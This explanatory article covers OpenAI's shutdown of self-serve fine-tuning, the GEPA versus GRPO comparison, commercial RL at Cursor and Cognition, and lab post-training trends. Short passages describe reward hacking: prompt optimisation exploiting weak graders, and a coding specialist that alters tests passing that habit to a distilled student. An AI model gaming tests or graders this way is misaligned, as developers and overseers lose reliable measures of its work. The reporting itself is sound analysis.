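| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date for o4-mini and its tuned versions |
| 31 October 2026 | Evals becomes read-only |
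| 30 November 2026 | Shutdown date for Evals |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | Shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions |

RFT at OpenAI almost certainly ended in October, more than two months before the official last day for new jobs. Customers could use RFT only on o4-mini, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 23 October as the shutdown date for both the original model and the tuned versions. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported on 27 October that OpenAI had switched off several models due to close that day, but did not mention o4-mini. By mid-November, o4-mini was no longer on OpenAI's list of models awaiting shutdown.

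A tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires the model it was made from. A customer who uses SFT to tune GPT-4.1 mini at the start of January 2027 will have about a week to use the result before the shutdown. OpenAI announced the shutdown three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models. It says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

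The customer loses the changes to the weights that it paid for, but keeps the training tasks and the grader, which it can use to test or tune another model.

### OpenAI's reasons and other people's guesses

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, and that changing the prompt is now cheaper and faster than tuning. As a result, it wrote, "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

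This is a good reason to stop offering SFT, which many customers used to teach a model a format, but a weaker reason to stop offering RFT, which OpenAI had recommended for tasks where experts agree on the answer and models get it wrong. A model that returns every renewal date in the right format can still return the wrong date. The quoted parts of the email contain no separate reason for ending RFT.

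Others have suggested different motives. One developer guessed in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that OpenAI was short of processors and might bring tuning back once it had more data centres. A user in another thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, thought the company wanted to save money. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, argues that tuning works but is too expensive, time-consuming and risky for vendors and users compared with the alternatives. None of them offers evidence about OpenAI's decision.

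### Voss's two groups of developers

In Arize's *The end of fine-tuning*, Laurie Voss, the company's head of developer relations, sees the closure as a sign that developers have split into two groups. He says a few specialist companies train models more than ever, by running RL continuously in their own products. Everyone else leaves the weights unchanged and improves the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, tests and feedback around the model. Voss calls the groups the 1% and the 99%, but he takes these numbers from a slogan rather than a survey.

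He thinks the main problems are that tuning damages a model's other skills in ways nobody fully controls, that providers retire the underlying models, and that new models already do what most people used SFT for. He does not blame a lack of data, since a few hundred good examples are often enough. RL can still give a company a lasting advantage, but it takes a research team and a lot of computing. A developer can change a prompt in minutes, read exactly what changed, and often keep the improvement when switching to a new model.

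Both groups need evals. Voss describes a reward function as an eval that somebody has decided to optimise against, so a company in either group has to be able to measure its product to improve it.

Arize sells tools for testing and monitoring AI products, so it benefits if most companies work on the harness. The division into two groups also leaves out small tuning projects. The disease-gene experiment with Llama cost about $50, and Voss himself notes that some services tune open models for less than a dollar per million training tokens. A company with one narrow, checkable task can afford to try RL even if it isn't a research laboratory.

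### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Developers can also automate the work on prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present a method that uses an eval to improve a prompt without changing any weights. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. The software starts with a pool containing one simple prompt and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool and tries it on a few training tasks.
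2. It records the model's reasoning, tool calls and scores, along with any text from the grader, such as a compiler's error message.
3. A language model reads the record, looks for the cause of the failures and rewrites the prompt.
4. The software tries the new prompt on the same tasks. If the score improves, the prompt joins the pool, and the software scores it on a validation set.

When the budget runs out, the software returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

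Suppose a model answers 2026-12-31 for the contract that renews on 1 March 2027. In GRPO, the string check scores this answer 0, and the model has to find a better one by trial and error. In GEPA, this one failure can be enough for the language model to identify that the date came from the notice clause and add an instruction not to confuse the notice deadline with the renewal date.

The "Pareto" in the name refers to how the software picks a prompt in the first step. Suppose three prompts have these results on four validation contracts:

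| Prompt | Contract 1 | Contract 2 | Contract 3 | Contract 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| B | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| C | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

The software drops C because A does at least as well on every contract and better on one. It keeps B, the only prompt that handles the fourth contract. It then chooses randomly between A and B, weighting each by the number of contracts on which it scores best, so A has a 75% chance and B 25%. Always picking A would be simpler, but the search could miss what B does right. In a test on four tasks, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best prompt.

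### GEPA compared with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared the two methods on the open model Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task:

| Task | Before (%) | GRPO (%) | GEPA (%) | GEPA rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
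| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks, and 5.9 points higher on average. Its leads on IFBench and LiveBench-Math are small enough to be due to chance. GRPO's lead on AIME could be too, since six points on a 30-problem test is less than two problems.

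The paper says GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, although the whole search used 3,593. Averaged over the six tasks, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO. Neither figure includes the calls to the model that rewrites the prompts.

GEPA also works on models whose weights are closed. It raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini from 53.0% to 65.2% on the same tasks. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's score to 62.0%. When a provider retires a model, a company may therefore keep much of the benefit of an improved prompt, but it loses the benefit of tuned weights.

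The comparison may make GRPO look worse than it is. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. In contrast, the best GRPO run by Pyatkin and colleagues raised a different 8-billion-parameter model by 19 points on IFBench, using training data made for that kind of task. The GRPO runs in the table used LoRA, but full training gave similar results.

GEPA's largest gains also came on tasks where the original prompt may have been poor. In HotpotQA, the model searches once, reads a summary of the results, and writes a second search query. The original prompt for this step only instructed the model to write a query from the question and the summary. GEPA's prompt instructs it to search for the missing information. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region. A person who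 understood the task could have written much of this, so the fairest test would also include a carefully written human prompt.

### Retests and objections

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) includes such a test, in which a DeepSeek reasoning model solved problems from MATH-500. GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%. A prompt written by hand raised it by 2.0 points, which could have been chance.

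The model probably did not get better at mathematics, though. GEPA's prompt included instructions to give only the final answer after the reasoning and to match the format of the reference answers, for example by using exact values instead of decimals. Some answers that the grader had rejected for their form now counted as correct. The responses were also shorter, which cut the average wait from 66 to 46 seconds. These gains are useful to a customer, but they come from one run of GEPA, and another run might find a worse prompt.

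*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns against concluding that one method is generally better. It cites a simpler prompt search that also competes well with GRPO, although GRPO wins on some tasks. A method's results depend on what behaviour it can produce, how efficiently it searches, and how much information it gets from the grader. GEPA may win because it reads error messages while GRPO receives only a score. A win for that reason is weak evidence of what each could achieve with unlimited attempts. A prompt may not be enough if a task needs a skill that is hard to put into words.

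Prompt optimisation can also exploit a weak grader. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tested GEPA in environments with known loopholes. It suggests that GEPA may find fewer exploits than RL because it makes a few large changes instead of many small ones. When GEPA does find an exploit, a developer can read it in the prompt. GEPA was also given the responses and rewards of a model trained with RL, so that it could describe in a prompt what that model had learned. This could help a developer see why a tuned model's score has risen.

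*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) combines the two methods by using GEPA to update a set of prompts after every six steps of RL. The software divides the attempts at each question among the prompts, so with two prompts and eight attempts, each prompt gets four. It then calculates the advantages over the whole group. If one prompt leads to more correct answers, more of its attempts have a positive advantage, and the weight updates reinforce more of the behavior that prompt produced.

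### Cursor and Cognition train on their own products

The code editor Cursor has a strong case for tuning. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Arize's summary of a September 2025 report by Cursor. Cursor uses the programmers' choices as rewards and updates the model's weights with a policy gradient. It can release a new checkpoint, collect responses to it and return them to training within two hours. This speed helps because a policy gradient works best on attempts from the current model.

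The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and ignore about 49 instead of 70. A model could also raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only the most obvious edits, but the number of accepted suggestions would then probably fall.

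Cursor's users constantly show which suggestions they want, so the company did not have to write a grader to predict this. Few companies have this much feedback. Even for Cursor, an accepted suggestion may contain a bug that nobody notices until later.

Cognition, which makes coding agents, trained its model SWE-1.5 by starting from a strong open model and running RL in tens of thousands of coding environments at once, on thousands of processors. During training, the model worked inside Cognition's own harness. When staff found problems with the harness, they changed its tools and prompts and trained the model again on the new version, whereas a company that rents a closed model can change only the harness.

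Both companies reported their own results, and neither example shows what the same money could have achieved if spent on better prompts. The examples do show that RL can be part of a commercial product's regular development, which OpenAI's small customer jobs could not show.

### Where a company can still tune a model

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, was still expanding RFT in April 2026. That month it made o4-mini available for training at a lower price in 13 regions and added three versions of GPT-4.1 as graders. Microsoft pauses any RFT job that reaches $5,000 in training and grading costs so that the customer can decide whether to continue.

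But the service relies on models near retirement. In June, Microsoft listed 16 October 2026 as the retirement date for o4-mini. It has promised to keep tuned models running after their base models retire (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). In the same announcement, Microsoft let current customers keep training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but it did not mention o4-mini. A customer with a tuned o4-mini can therefore expect to use it for longer at Microsoft than at OpenAI, but may not be able to train it again.

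Amazon offers a service for tuning agents. Sawers reports that in May 2026 customers could still tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon and Gemini through Google's cloud, though he does not say whether this included RL.

Open models give customers more control. Thinking Machines rents out training through Tinker, which uses LoRA to keep costs down. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that LoRA often gives worse results than full training, but the company found no such loss in its own RL experiments. Customers can also tune its Inkling Small model in a web browser and download the model's weights for free, according to The Decoder. Prime Intellect also sells RL training.

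If a company has its own copy of an open model and of the weights it added, no provider can retire the tuned model. But the company has to run the model itself or pay someone else to, and it has to tune again to benefit from newer models.

### How much computing the laboratories spend on RL

Large laboratories have moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI's customers. Lambert compares the processor-hours that three models used for RL and for pretraining:

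| Model | RL as a multiple of pretraining |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | About 0.05 |
| Beam (October 2026) | More than 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 4 (estimate) |

Beam is a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. The company pretrained it on 6,144 processors for less than four weeks, using at most 4.1 million processor-hours. It then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 processors for four weeks, using about 7.1 million processor-hours. The figure for Inkling 2 Small is less certain because Lambert had to estimate how many processors Thinking Machines used for pretraining, which the company did not disclose.

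Processor-hours overstate RL's share of the calculations, because RL spends much of its time generating text one token at a time, and processors do less arithmetic per hour during that work. Even so, the change since R1 is too large to be explained by how Lambert measures it.

He also reproduces figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. From early 2024 to late 2026, pretraining fell from 67% of their computing to 7%, while post-training, including RL, rose from 5% to 55%. These figures, which are estimates for the later quarters, make the forum user's guess about scarce processors more plausible, because OpenAI could not use the processors serving tuning customers for its own RL. They don't show that the service closed for this reason.

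A large run may now cover about a million environments and use more than 10,000 processors for weeks. Language-model graders and monitoring require computing beyond that used to generate rollouts. In a November talk, Lambert cites an OpenAI estimate that monitoring its models' reasoning adds about 20% to the computing needed to run those models. He warns that researchers outside the large laboratories are losing the ability to study complete post-training, as had already happened with pretraining by 2023.

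### Specialist models merged into one

In 2026, several laboratories stopped putting one model through every stage of post-training. They now train a separate specialist for each field and combine the specialists at the end. Lambert traces the method to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and reports that DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and OpenAI's latest GPT models also use it. It has three stages:

1. The laboratory uses SFT to give one model a general foundation in reasoning.
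2. It makes several copies and trains each in one field, such as mathematics or programming, with further SFT and then RL.
3. It trains a single model, the student, to match each specialist in that specialist's field.

The second stage closely resembles RFT. The laboratory can give each field its own grader, settings and schedule. Quick mathematics problems don't have to wait for long programming tasks, and a mistake in one field's training doesn't ruin the others.

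The third stage is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Unlike in ordinary distillation, the student writes its own answer, and the specialist, acting as the teacher, calculates how likely it would have been to write each token in the same place. In the usual form of the method, the training signal for a token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the student gives "2027" a probability of 0.5 at the start of a renewal date. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the signal is +0.59 and training makes the token more likely, while a teacher probability of 0.1 gives a signal of −1.61 and makes it less likely. Unlike GRPO, this method gives each token its own signal, so the student can learn from far fewer attempts than the specialist needed.

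The student should also forget less than if it copied the specialists' text, because it learns from its own answers. RL forgets less than SFT for the same reason. But the student can also pick up a specialist's faults. If the programming specialist has learned to alter tests, it will assign a high probability to altering them, and training will reward the student for doing the same. The laboratory therefore needs to test each specialist for reward hacking before merging it.

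Customers can't run these stages on a closed model. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) raises the concern that laboratories train their models to work in their own harnesses while removing the tools others would need to adapt those models. Its evidence is one developer's trouble getting GPT and Claude to behave as he wanted in an open-source harness called Pi. A fairer test would run the same model on the same tasks in its maker's harness and in several others, and compare the scores.
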